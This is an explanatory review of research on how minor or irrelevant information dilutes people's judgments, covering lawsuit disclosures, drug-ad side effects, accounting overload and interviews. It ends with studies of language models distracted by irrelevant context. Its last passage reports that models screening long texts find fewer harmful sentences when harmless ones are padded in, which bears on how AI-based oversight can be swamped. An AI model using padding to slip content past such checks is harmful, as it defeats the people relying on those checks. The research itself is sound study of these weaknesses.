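Some writers benefit when their readers react less strongly, such as a company that has to tell investors about a serious lawsuit. If dilution works on investors, the company could reduce their concern without lying or leaving anything out by also telling them about smaller lawsuits.

### Adding minor lawsuits to a serious one

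In 2008 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for US companies, proposed that companies disclose more of the lawsuits they face. The existing rule required them to disclose a lawsuit if a material loss, one large enough to matter to investors, was at least "reasonably possible". The proposal lowered the threshold to "more than remote". *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds* (Fanning, 2011) cites research in which people took "remote" to mean a chance of about 10% and "reasonably possible" to mean 50% to 60%. The new rule would therefore have added many lawsuits that were unlikely to cost a company much.

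Adding an unlikely lawsuit to the list can't reduce the total risk. If the lawsuits are independent and have chances p₁, p₂ and so on of causing a material loss, then

chance of at least one material loss = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each extra lawsuit multiplies the chance of avoiding a material loss by a number no greater than 1, so the risk of at least one loss rises or stays the same. If one lawsuit has a 50% chance of causing a loss, adding three independent lawsuits with a 15% chance each raises the total risk from 50% to 69%. Even if the lawsuits aren't independent, the total can't fall below 50%, because the first one would still cause a loss half the time. But a reader who averaged the four chances would estimate the risk at 24%.

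To find out what investors do, Fanning asked 150 people, most of them MBA students, to read the financial statements of a fictitious drug company. They rated how likely the company was to suffer a material loss from the lawsuits it had disclosed, from 0 (not at all likely) to 10 (very likely). The question covered only disclosed lawsuits, so participants had no reason to consider any the company might have left out.

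Some participants read about a single lawsuit with a reasonably possible loss. Others read about the same lawsuit and three minor ones, each with a chance of loss the company called slightly more than remote. In one version of the longer list, the company described the lawsuits plainly and put the serious one first. In the other, it slanted the description to make them all seem unimportant.

Fanning also varied what participants stood to gain. Some earned $15 if the company outperformed a rival and $5 if it didn't. Others earned the $15 only if it did worse, like short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. The rest earned a flat $10 and played the role of prospective investors. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for participants' views of how prone the drug industry was to lawsuits.

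| Participants | Serious lawsuit only | Plus three minor ones, plain | Plus three minor ones, slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective investors | 6.73 | 5.54 | 4.93 |
| Shareholders | 4.92 | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| Short sellers | 7.18 | 7.43 | 4.76 |

The three minor lawsuits, described plainly, lowered prospective investors' average risk rating by 1.19 points, although they could only have increased the total risk. They did not significantly change the ratings of shareholders or short sellers. Fanning suggests that shareholders were already rating the risk as low as they could justify, and short sellers as high as they could.

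The finding about prospective investors is tentative. The two groups had only 19 and 18 people, and the drop was significant only in a one-tailed test. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 2.5 points to a rise of about 0.1.

The minor lawsuits could justify a lower rating only if they were strong evidence that the serious one was less risky. A reader might suspect that if a company attracts many flimsy lawsuits, the serious one is flimsy too. But with the chances in the example above, the reader would have to cut the serious lawsuit's risk from 50% to below 19% before the total fell. The company also described that risk in the same words in every version.

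Because the total risk cannot fall, at least one of the two average ratings must be wrong, which was harder to establish with the student's grades. We don't know which rating is wrong. People who read about the serious lawsuit alone may have overrated it, as people overrated the ice cream cone when they saw it by itself.

### Slanting the list

The slanted version contained the same four lawsuits with the same stated chances of loss. It opened by noting how often drug companies are sued and stressing how low the threshold for disclosure was. It then ran the lawsuits together without separate labels and put the serious one in the middle. Fanning drew on companies' real disclosures to design it.

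This version lowered the short sellers' average rating from 7.43 to 4.76, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. They had a financial reason to look for trouble, yet they ended up as relaxed as the shareholders. According to one marketing theory of persuasion, the slant should have backfired with them, because people resist messages that don't suit their goals. According to a theory from political science, selective emphasis should sway everyone. The results fitted the second theory better. Only 12 short sellers read the plain version and 17 the slanted one, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

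It's less clear that the short sellers were diluting the serious lawsuit. Some may never have noticed it in the middle of an unlabelled list, in which case it was hidden rather than diluted. Fanning checked whether participants remembered how many lawsuits there were, and 89% answered correctly, but the only options were one and four. She reports no check on whether they remembered the serious one. The slanted version also changed the introduction, the labels and the order together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

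Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey (2015) point out in *Unintended consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds* that a low threshold gives a company a plausible excuse for listing many unimportant risks. That excuse could make a suspicious reader less wary. The buyer of the house with the cracked beam might wonder why the builder wrote two pages about paint, but would have no reason to wonder if the law required builders to describe it.

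### Minor side effects in drug advertisements

Stronger evidence that minor risks dilute serious ones comes from advertisements for prescription drugs. Only the United States and New Zealand let companies aim these advertisements at consumers. US rules require the advertisements to give side effects as well as benefits, so a commercial may list dry mouth alongside suicidal thoughts.

*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans on how people react to these lists. In the five shown in the table, some participants were given a list of only the severe side effects, and others were given a list that included the minor ones too. Both groups then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7.

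| Drug | Material | Severe side effects only | Severe and minor side effects | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | Audio commercial | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta | Print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify | One-page fact box | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta | Advertisement text | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (fictitious) | Short description | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

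The minor side effects lowered the ratings every time. Pooling these results with another experiment's gave an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.37. The effect is small, about a third of a point on the scale, but the estimate is much more precise than Fanning's. This result doesn't conflict with the failed replication on grades, because a headache is weak evidence that a drug is harmful, whereas the student's cheerfulness was meant to be irrelevant.

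The Cymbalta experiment also tested whether people had simply missed the serious facts. Participants heard either the full 78-second commercial or a 75-second version without nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version remembered more of the severe side effects (3.18 on average, compared with 2.78) but still rated the side effects as less severe. If the longer list had overloaded them, they would have remembered fewer. In a separate experiment, putting the minor side effects first or last made no significant difference, so people weren't just giving extra weight to the latest items, as they may have done with the beads.

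The wording of the questions is a problem, because a person asked how serious a drug's side effects are could reasonably give an average, and adding dry mouth to the list does lower that average. But in four of the experiments, participants also rated the overall risk of using the drug, which an extra side effect can't reduce. Those ratings fell too, by 0.30 to 0.37 points.

Another possibility is that the minor side effects changed what people thought about the severe ones. The description of Xylopinol didn't give the frequency of any side effect. A list that runs from suicidal thoughts to dry mouth may look like standard legal text covering every effect any patient has ever reported, so a reader may conclude that the severe effects are rare. The reader would then be guessing why the company wrote the list rather than making a mistake in combining risks.

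In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group saw the full list with the severe side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as for the severe side effects alone. Sivanathan and Kakkar take this as evidence of averaging, because the red type should make people give the severe effects more weight. But red type would also make the list look less like routine legal text, so the result fits both explanations.

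They also conclude that listing minor side effects makes a drug more attractive, but the evidence for this is weaker. In three of the experiments, they found no direct effect on how attractive the drug seemed. They found only that the minor side effects lowered the severity ratings, and that people who gave lower ratings tended to like the drug more. Drug companies may therefore gain less from these lists than the severity ratings suggest.

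### What is the reader looking for?

Dilution helps a company with bad news to report, but it can hurt one with good news. Meyvis and Janiszewski found that irrelevant facts weakened consumers' belief in a product's benefit, and they explain this by how people search for information. A shopper who wants a waterproof jacket looks for signs that a jacket is waterproof and sorts each fact as confirming this or not. Sealed seams confirm it, but a choice of four colours doesn't, so the shopper counts the colours against the jacket, overlooking that they aren't evidence of a leak either.

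Unlike averaging, this explanation requires people to be looking for something in particular. Meyvis and Janiszewski found that dilution depended on whether people had the benefit in mind when they processed the information. The explanation also assumes that the shopper recognises the fact as irrelevant. Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto showed in 1994 that an irrelevant feature whose value is hard to judge can make people prefer a brand. One of their examples was a shampoo containing silk, which a company spokesman admitted did nothing for hair.

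If this explanation also holds for bad news, the effect of padding should depend on what the reader is looking for. Investors would count harmless facts as failing to confirm whatever they were looking for, so those looking for signs of danger would become less worried and those looking for signs of safety would become more worried. Padding would then work better for a company with something to hide if its readers look for danger.

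The Concerta experiment offers a limited test, because Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked how safe the drug would be to take. Adding the minor side effects to the list raised the average safety rating from 3.14 to 3.47. If people had been looking for signs of safety, a longer list of side effects should have lowered the rating. But the same people also answered questions about seriousness and risk, so they may have been looking for signs of danger instead. A better test would be to tell some participants, before they read the list, that they would judge only the drug's safety.

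### Do people know that extra items can backfire?

Interested parties can use dilution deliberately only if they know it exists, and most people don't seem to. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) asked some participants to choose what to include in an offer or a penalty, and others to judge the result. Most of those choosing added a minor item that made the judgments less favourable to their purpose.

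| Main item | Extra item | Presenters who chose to add it | Judgment without the extra item | Judgment with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover | One free song | 11 of 12 | $242 | $177 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool | Three-star restaurant | 54 of 75 | $109 a night | $92 a night |
| $750 fine for littering | Two hours of community service | 25 of 29 | 5.83 for severity | 5.22 for severity |
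| $1,750 scholarship | $15 for textbooks | 32 of 50 | 4.29 for generosity | 3.34 for generosity |

Some of these judgments are easier to defend than others. A mediocre restaurant is a reason to think less of a hotel, particularly for someone who would otherwise have imagined a good one. Giving $15 for textbooks may seem petty and make the giver look less generous. But a free song can't make an iPod worth $65 less. Only 42 people judged the iPod, and the difference was barely significant, so the true drop is probably smaller.

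The littering penalty is the closest parallel to the lawsuits because both its parts are bad for the offender. Adding two hours of community service to a fine makes the penalty harsher, yet students rated the combination as less severe than the fine alone. The presenters were government employees whose task was to discourage littering.

If people make the same mistake when they want to seem harmless, they will leave out minor bad news that would have helped them. Nobody in these experiments had that goal, but the dispute over the 2008 proposal may be an example. According to Fanning, senior litigators from 13 companies, including Pfizer and Boeing, signed a letter against it, complaining that people often file lawsuits for publicity and later drop them. They may have had other good reasons to object, but the rule might have made their companies look less risky to some investors.

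Weaver and colleagues attribute the paradox to different ways of thinking. A presenter considers each item separately and includes any that adds some value, while the audience forms a single impression of the whole. They tested this by telling some participants to memorise the parts of the scholarship and others to form a general impression of it. Memorising made people's judgments more like a sum of the parts' values, while forming an impression made them more like an average. In another experiment, prompting presenters to think about the big picture helped them predict the audience's judgments.

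But the presenters also saw the offer both with and without the extra item, while each member of the audience saw only one version. Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* found in four later studies that people average when they judge a package by itself and add when they compare two side by side. Krüger's *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (2014) also reports that people like a package with an add-on more when they can compare it with the same package without one, and suggests that this is because the comparison draws attention to the add-on.

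Seeing a slanted report beside a plain one might also protect people from the slant. Before the main experiment, Fanning showed 29 accounting students both versions of the longer list of lawsuits. Asked how strategic each version was, they rated the slanted one 8.17 out of 10 and the plain one 4.48, and every student picked the plain one as more objective. The short sellers saw only one version, but they were also different people answering a different question, so the contrast is only suggestive.

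### Padding without a plan

Companies may pad their reports without meaning to influence anyone. US rules don't require them to disclose immaterial information, but regulators complain that they disclose a lot of it. In *How Material Are Disclosures in Annual Reports?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, accounting professor Jenna D'Adduzio looked for signs of this in 36,655 annual reports from 1997 to 2017. D'Adduzio divided every dollar amount in a report by the company's total assets and took the median. For the average report, this median fell by 34%, from almost 2% of assets to 1.3%.

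This is an indirect measure of padding. A small sum can be important, and the median would also fall if companies' assets grew faster than the amounts they reported. The measure ignores anything without a dollar figure, such as a lawsuit for an unspecified sum.

Companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed smaller amounts, and so did those with more cautious managers, which suggests that the motive is self-protection. Investors can sue a company for omitting something that turns out to matter, whereas including something trivial carries little risk. A manager who wants to avoid a lawsuit may therefore write much the same report as one who wants to bury bad news, so readers can't treat padding as a sign of bad faith.

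Adding true but minor facts could still dilute bad news. This may be most common at the companies investors have most reason to worry about, since those with the highest risk of lawsuits include the smallest amounts in their reports. But D'Adduzio found only mixed evidence that reports with smaller amounts leave investors more uncertain, and no evidence that they are more useful. The study didn't test whether investors underrate serious items in these reports.

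### The case for long disclosures

Some investors reject the complaint that companies disclose too much. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, brought a 1,000-page annual report to a congressional hearing to show how burdensome disclosure had become. Peters, who heads financial reporting policy at the CFA Institute (an association of investment professionals), replied in a 2026 opinion article that page counts hardly matter, because investors read reports electronically and increasingly use AI to analyse them. The institute had found in 2013 that investors weren't complaining about the volume.

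Software that finds the serious lawsuit helps more with overload than with dilution, because the investor may still underrate the lawsuit after seeing it. People also don't know when irrelevant information is making them underrate a fact, so we wouldn't expect them to complain about it.

Peters also points out that AI tools can compare this year's report with last year's and show which risks a company has added or reworded. Investors could then see the two reports side by side, and people tend to add information instead of averaging it when they compare things this way. An investor who saw that the new report listed three minor lawsuits in addition to last year's serious one would find it hard to conclude that the company had become safer. Nobody seems to have tested this with real reports.

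Longer lists can also tell investors about serious lawsuits that a strict threshold might keep out of the report. An investor who underrates a lawsuit by a point or two is still better informed than one who has never heard of it. Fanning's experiment couldn't measure this benefit because every version included the serious lawsuit. Investors had asked for a lower threshold because companies too often said nothing about a lawsuit until they had already lost money on it, and the vague phrase "reasonably possible" made that silence easy to justify.

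## Does more information make managers and experts decide worse?

Accounting researchers took up the question of how much companies should tell investors long before the 2008 proposal on lawsuits. In the late 1960s, they borrowed from psychology the idea that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A graph of decision quality against the amount of information would then look like an upside-down U.

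### Where the inverted U came from

*Information overload in the information age* (Roetzel, 2018), a review of business research, describes the inverted U as the prevailing view. On this view, decisions improve with more information until people reach the limit of what they can process, and then get worse.

The curve goes back to an experiment that Streufert and Schroder published in 1965. Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023), in *Information overload research in accounting*, describe how groups played a tactical game about invading an island while the researchers varied how much information they received. Some groups were made up of people who had scored very high on a test of abstract thinking, and others of people who had scored very low. The number of a group's decisions that built on one another rose with the amount of information and then fell. The high scorers made more of these linked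 decisions, but both kinds of group peaked at the same amount of information.

This measured how elaborate the groups' plans were, not how good they were. A general can issue five carefully linked orders based on a false report. Hartmann and Weißenberger make the same objection, that linking more items together can't improve a decision if the items are irrelevant or repeat what people already know.

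In 1996 the accounting researcher Errol Iselin drew separate curves for different kinds of information. Useful information helps less as more of it arrives, because later items add less to what the reader knows, and it also makes the task harder by giving the reader more to combine. If the added difficulty eventually outweighs the benefit, decision quality rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. Irrelevant information only adds difficulty, so on this account decisions should get worse from the first irrelevant item.

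That sounds like dilution, but experiments on overload can easily miss it. Suppose a loan officer thinks a company has a 90% chance of going bankrupt, and irrelevant details lower the estimate to 70%. The officer is much less confident but still predicts bankruptcy. Experiments in this field usually count correct predictions, so they would record no change.

### How researchers measure load

Most experiments vary the number of cues, meaning separate pieces of information such as a company's sales or debts. A researcher can increase that number by adding a new kind of figure, adding another year of a figure that is already there, or splitting a total into its parts. Splitting a total may also save people some work if they needed the parts anyway.

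Other experiments vary how many of the cues are useful. Researchers usually call a cue relevant if it helps a statistical model predict the outcome, or if experts say it matters. They call it redundant if it closely tracks another cue. A cue can be both, like a second thermometer in the same room.

A few experiments keep the material the same but give people less time. This matches the 1990 definition of overload by Schick and colleagues, which is based strictly on time.

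These methods do not always give the same result. In an internal auditing task that Davis and Davis published in 1996, adding information did not affect how consistent people's judgments were. But as the amount of information per unit of time increased, consistency first fell and then rose, in a U-shaped pattern.

### What the accounting experiments found

Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed 57 papers, some of which tested whether more information changed the accuracy of people's decisions. The table counts the results they list. One study appears three times because it tested three kinds of information.

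| Information added | Accuracy rose | Rose, then fell | Fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind not specified | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Redundant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Totals split into parts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Only three of the 22 results show the full inverted U. Some of the others may reflect part of one, since an experiment that compares only two amounts of information can't reveal a rise followed by a fall. But nine show no significant change. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy tends to fall once the information load passes a certain level, and they rate this tendency as moderate rather than clear. They counted significant results and did not estimate the size of the effect, so a few small experiments that missed a real decline could have changed their conclusion.

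Two of the three inverted Us also have weaknesses. In 2012, Hirsch and Volnhals gave people an investment problem, but those with the fewest cues did not have enough information to find the best answer, so the rising half of the curve was built into the task. Participants did not notice that their decisions got worse when they had too many cues. They felt more overloaded with the ideal number of cues than with too few, but not significantly more so with too many than with the ideal number.

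Impink and colleagues found an inverted U outside the laboratory in 2021. They used key words in companies' filings to estimate how much information regulations had added, and compared this with the accuracy of analysts' earnings forecasts. Forecasts were most accurate when regulations had added a moderate amount. This result is more persuasive than most because it comes from analysts doing their real jobs. However, companies that face the most regulation may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show what analysts did with any particular fact.

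Casey's 1980 experiment with loan officers found no decline in accuracy with more information. Each officer used one of three packages of information to predict which companies would go bankrupt. The smallest contained financial ratios, which compare one figure in a company's accounts with another. The middle one added the balance sheet and income statement, and the largest also included the notes to the accounts. Predictions were more accurate with the balance sheet and income statement than with the ratios alone. Adding the notes did not improve accuracy further, and officers with more to read appeared to take longer.

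So the officers' accuracy leveled off. They may have skipped the notes, read them and learned nothing new, or found some helpful and others misleading. Casey scored only their final predictions, so the result is consistent with all three explanations.

Rakoto's 2005 experiment separated relevant, redundant and irrelevant cues, so it shows more clearly which kind of information does harm. The task was again to judge whether companies were in financial trouble, but Rakoto compared people's answers with those of a statistical model. Adding relevant or irrelevant cues made no significant difference, while adding redundant cues made the judgments less accurate.

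Redundant cues could have the opposite effect to dilution and make judgments too extreme. When a company's profits fall, its profit as a share of sales and its profit as a share of assets will usually both fall. A reader who treats these as independent warnings counts the same bad news twice and ends up too worried. Belkaoui found in 1984 that redundant ratios made people more overconfident, which fits this explanation, but their predictions also became more accurate. Hartmann and Weißenberger suggest that the amount of material may explain why Belkaoui's and Rakoto's results differ, since Belkaoui added a few more ratios and Rakoto added whole financial statements.

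The table does contain one decline from irrelevant cues, in an experiment Iselin published in 1993. But Iselin classed a cue as useless if its correlation with another cue was 0.85 or higher, which makes it redundant. Under this rule, a near copy of the best predictor would count as useless, although it would be an excellent predictor by itself. Iselin's result therefore agrees with Rakoto's about redundant cues and is weak evidence about irrelevant ones.

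These experiments offer almost no evidence that truly irrelevant figures make accounting predictions less accurate. This is compatible with the finding that irrelevant material moves auditors' risk ratings toward the middle, because a rating can move a long way without making a right answer wrong.

### Did people miss the facts or give them less weight?

To tell overload from dilution when a decision gets worse, a researcher has to find out what the reader looked at.

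In some experiments, researchers record which figures people select. In a 1983 experiment by Shields, people looked at more figures when the report contained more, but at a smaller share of the total. Swain and Haka found the same in 2000 among people choosing between investments, whose searches also became more variable. These are cases of overlooked facts, since people can't weigh a figure they never opened. Overlooking a fact isn't always a mistake, though, because someone who skips 30 minor figures to study the ten important ones is reading sensibly.

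Another method is to have people judge many companies and then use regression to estimate how much each cue influenced their answers. Chewning and Harrell did this in 1990 and divided participants into those who showed signs of overload and those who did not. In the overloaded group, fewer cues influenced people's answers when eight were available than when six were, though the participants were unaware of this.

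A fall in the number of cues people used is more striking than a fall in the share they used, because it means that people given two more cues stopped using some of the others. But Chewning and Harrell had sorted people into groups by how their use of cues changed. If everyone's use of cues varied a little by chance, this sorting would still produce a group whose use fell. And a regression can't show whether a person overlooked a cue or saw it and gave it almost no weight, because the person's answers would look the same either way.

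People's own reports of how they use information aren't conclusive either. In a 1998 experiment by Stocks and Tuttle, people who received more cues said they used more of them, but regression analysis showed that they used a smaller share.

Roetzel found a lack of research on people who run out of time to read everything, such as an auditing team with more vouchers than it can open. In two well-known experiments on time pressure, Roetzel points out, participants could read everything but were overwhelmed by the quantity. Yet running out of time may be the most common way for a decisive fact to go unnoticed at work.

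### More data and more confidence

*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), a talk to investment researchers, described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict race results from the horses' records. Slovic was interested in the stress of information overload and thought handicapping resembled investment analysis. The study later became well known through a book on intelligence analysis from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.

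Each handicapper chose the five facts they would most want from a list of 88 about a horse's past performance, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would want if they could have more. For each of 40 past races, they made a prediction from their five facts, revised it with 10, 20 and then 40 facts, and said each time how confident they were. *Additional information*, an online chapter on decision making, gives most of the figures in the table.

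| Items of data per horse | Winners predicted correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 20 | about the same | above 24% |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

There were ten horses in each race, so guessing would have picked the winner 10% of the time. With five items of information, the handicappers beat that and judged their own accuracy realistically. With 40, they were no better at picking winners but much more confident. A bettor who believes a horse has a 30% chance of winning will accept odds of a little over 2 to 1, but if the true chance is 17%, anything below about 5 to 1 loses money in the long run.

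In part of the talk quoted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic warns that the flat average is somewhat misleading. With more information, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. These differences may be due to chance, because 17% of 40 races is only about seven winners, and one extra winner changes a handicapper's score by 2.5 percentage points.

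When the handicappers judged races a second time, their rankings often changed, and they changed more when there was more data. This suggests that the extra items affected their thinking, but inconsistently. It doesn't show whether the handicappers gave less weight to the first five items or overlooked some of the other 35. They always received the data from least to most, so part of the rise in confidence could come from returning to the same race four times.

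Other researchers, including Tsai, Klayman and Hastie in 2008, have also found that people's confidence rises more than their accuracy as they receive more information. In a 1965 study by Oskamp, psychologists who received more and more information about a case soon stopped becoming more accurate but kept becoming more confident. In a 2007 study by Hall, Ariss and Todorov, extra information made people less accurate. They predicted the winners of basketball games from each team's record and the half-time score, and those who also learned the teams' names made worse predictions because they gave the names too much weight. A famous name is some guide to who will win, but it adds little once the record and the score are known.

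More information often makes people more confident, but not always. Most of the accounting experiments that measured confidence found no significant change, and one found a decrease.

### Why doesn't extra information lower confidence, as in dilution?

These results seem at first to contradict the dilution experiments. Handicappers became more confident when they were given 35 extra facts, whereas two neutral beads made people less sure which box they were looking at, and irrelevant white pixels made them less confident about which colour was more common.

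Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the experiments measure different things. The grade experiments recorded people's predictions but not how sure they were. A person could predict a grade average of 2.4 from study hours alone, predict a less extreme 2.8 after reading about the house plants, and still feel surer of the second answer because they now seem to know the student.

This doesn't explain the bead results, because participants gave a probability, so less extreme answers did mean less confidence. But the added information also differed. The neutral beads visibly favoured neither box, and the white pixels favoured neither colour, whereas the handicappers had picked their extra facts from a long list because they thought the facts would help. Most of those facts probably had some value, but added little to the first five. People may become less confident when new information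 seems to favour no answer, and more confident when it seems to support an answer they have already reached.

The handicappers also received their data in stages, whereas many participants in dilution experiments saw only one description and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who receives 20 more facts has an obvious reason to think they know more. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people either useful-looking or plainly useless facts, in one batch or in stages, and asking for a prediction and their confidence in it.

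### Interviews that make predictions worse

Unstructured interviews produce a lot of information that seems meaningful. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) tested whether these interviews help people predict students' grades.

At Carnegie Mellon University, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes. They then received the interviewee's previous grade average, learned that it was the best statistical predictor available, and predicted the interviewee's grades for a particular semester. Most of them also predicted a second student's grades from previous grades and some background information, without an interview.

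Dana and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual grades, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.61 without an interview and 0.31 with one. Previous grades alone had a correlation of 0.65, so the interviewers would have done better to use those grades as their predictions.

They can't have missed that number, because they received it immediately before making their prediction. The result is therefore much better evidence that the number lost weight than anything in the accounting experiments. But the interviews did more than dilute it. They must have moved predictions in different directions, raising some students and lowering others. If an interview had only moved every prediction halfway to the average, the correlation would have stayed at 0.61, because the predictions would have kept the same order and relative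 gaps. In a separate analysis, predictions also varied less with students' actual grades after an interview, as we would expect if previous grades had lost influence to the interviewer's impressions.

After a break halfway through some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly began answering by a rule that left the answers with no real information. The answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. Interviewers found these conversations as useful as the honest ones and made predictions that were no less accurate. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, the ability to build a coherent story out of almost any answers.

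Sensemaking may explain why the interviews did not make people cautious. An interviewer who decides that the student is disorganised, or secretly brilliant, has a reason to predict something other than an average grade. The accountable students read meaning into Robert's cheerfulness in much the same way.

The harm did not appear in a second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews. The correlation was 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Previous grades were also a poorer predictor for this set of students, with a correlation of 0.37, so there was less useful information for an interview to displace. When the researchers combined the two experiments, predictions were still significantly better without interviews.

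These correlations are uncertain because the first experiment involved only seven sets of grades and the second only eight. Participants in the first experiment also made the prediction without an interview after their other predictions, so practice may have improved it a little.

People often don't expect an interview to make judgments less accurate. After reading about the first study, 169 other students ranked the methods by how accurate they expected them to be, and 57% ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

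### Sports predictions made worse by details

People can also distract themselves. Kelly's (2015) dissertation, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people predicted the results of 724 professional sports games. Some picked only the winner of each game, while others first predicted a detail, such as the final score or each baseball team's number of hits.

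Kelly counted a prediction as wise if it named the team favoured by the betting odds, whether or not that team won, which removes much of the luck from the scores. People who only picked winners chose the favourite 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for those who predicted the score, either alone or along with the winner. The group that only picked winners chose the favourite more often in 17 of the 19 experiments.

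The kind of detail mattered when Kelly compared details relevant to a game, such as the number of saves by each hockey team's goalkeeper, with irrelevant ones, such as the temperature outside an indoor stadium.

| Detail predicted first | Wise predictions with the detail | Wise predictions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the game, other than the score | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Irrelevant to the game | 71.0% | 71.2% |

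Estimating the temperature takes about as much effort as estimating the number of saves, but it didn't make predictions worse, so tiredness and inattention are unlikely explanations. Thinking too hard doesn't explain the result either, because when Kelly offered four or five times the usual bonus for some games, people said they thought harder about those games, but their predictions did not get worse.

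Kelly proposes that predicting saves makes people think about goalkeepers, and that these thoughts then influence their prediction of who will win. A goalkeeper's skill matters, but the team's record already reflects it. To test this explanation, Kelly estimated how much people relied on two useful facts shown with most games: which team had the better record and which was playing at home. People who had predicted the score gave both facts less weight. People who had predicted another relevant detail gave less weight to home advantage, and perhaps slightly less to the record. Predicting irrelevant details did not significantly reduce the weight people gave to either fact.

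A regression usually can't distinguish a fact that people gave less weight from one they overlooked, but the comparison with irrelevant details helps here. Participants in that comparison group had just as much to fill in and saw the same facts on the screen, and they used the facts as much as ever. So the participants who had thought about hits and saves had probably seen the records too, but relied on them less.

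This is close to dilution, except that the participants supplied the distracting thoughts themselves. It also fits Fein and Hilton's distinction between plainly useless details and ones that seem relevant. A large set of predictions about real events is consistent with that distinction. People were fairly good at ignoring plainly useless details, such as the weather outside the stadium, but less good at ignoring ones that seemed relevant, such as facts about the goalkeeper.

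The effect on accuracy was small. The favourites won only 57.7% of these games, so picking them 2.5 percentage points less often would lower a person's share of correct predictions by about 0.4 percentage points. The same underweighting would matter more where the neglected fact predicts the outcome better than a team's record predicts a single game.

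## Are AI models that judge texts affected by irrelevant material?

People increasingly have language models read and weigh documents for them. These models are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Investors use them to analyse annual reports, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes their growing use as judgment assistants. Dilution in people doesn't seem to depend on tiredness or boredom, so models might be prone to it too, even though they don't get tired or bored.

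Most experiments on models measure accuracy by adding irrelevant material to questions with one right answer and counting the mistakes. As in the accounting experiments, this count can miss dilution, because a judgment can become less decisive without becoming wrong. A model can also make a mistake without dilution, for example by adding an irrelevant number to a sum with complete confidence.

### Mistakes in arithmetic and law

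Research on accuracy began with Shi and colleagues (2023), who added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems and found that models solved fewer of them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors from 1 to 15. In one of their problems, the model has to work out how many meat markets there are on an arts campus from a chain of statements linking that number to the numbers of other shops. Each distractor is a similar statement that the solution doesn't need, such as one giving the number of supermarkets on the engineering campus.

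Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta, attempted 100 problems per condition. A solution counted as correct only if every equation in it was right and used only quantities the model had already worked out. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Scores fell less on problems with fewer steps.

Irrelevant material affected the models' final answers less than their reasoning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, which the models had learned from worked examples. Chance may also have contributed. The problems used only remainders after division by five, which left five possible answers, so faulty reasoning would quite often lead to the right one.

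These mistakes aren't dilution, because the distractors looked exactly like the useful statements and the model's task was to work out which ones to use. A lack of training on such problems may partly explain the mistakes, since models trained on problems with many distractors did better, even on problems unlike those in their training.

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, added clearly irrelevant sentences describing beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions. In one version, they put 10 or 30 of these sentences before the question and the same number after it. In another, they put two between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer options. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, which are all small and fairly old models.

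Accuracy tended to fall in both versions, though the same padding sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's. Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions from such a small test. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so some of these changes could be due to chance. Lou and Shin expect that material closer to the subject would reduce accuracy more than scenery does, which would match Fein and Hilton's finding that details that seem relevant mislead people more.

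### Harmful sentences in a long list

Checking a long text for a few harmful passages is closer to an overseer's work than doing arithmetic is. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed hateful, offensive or toxic sentences with harmless ones and asked three small open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to list the harmful ones by number. With the number of harmful sentences fixed, the models found fewer of them when more harmless sentences were added.

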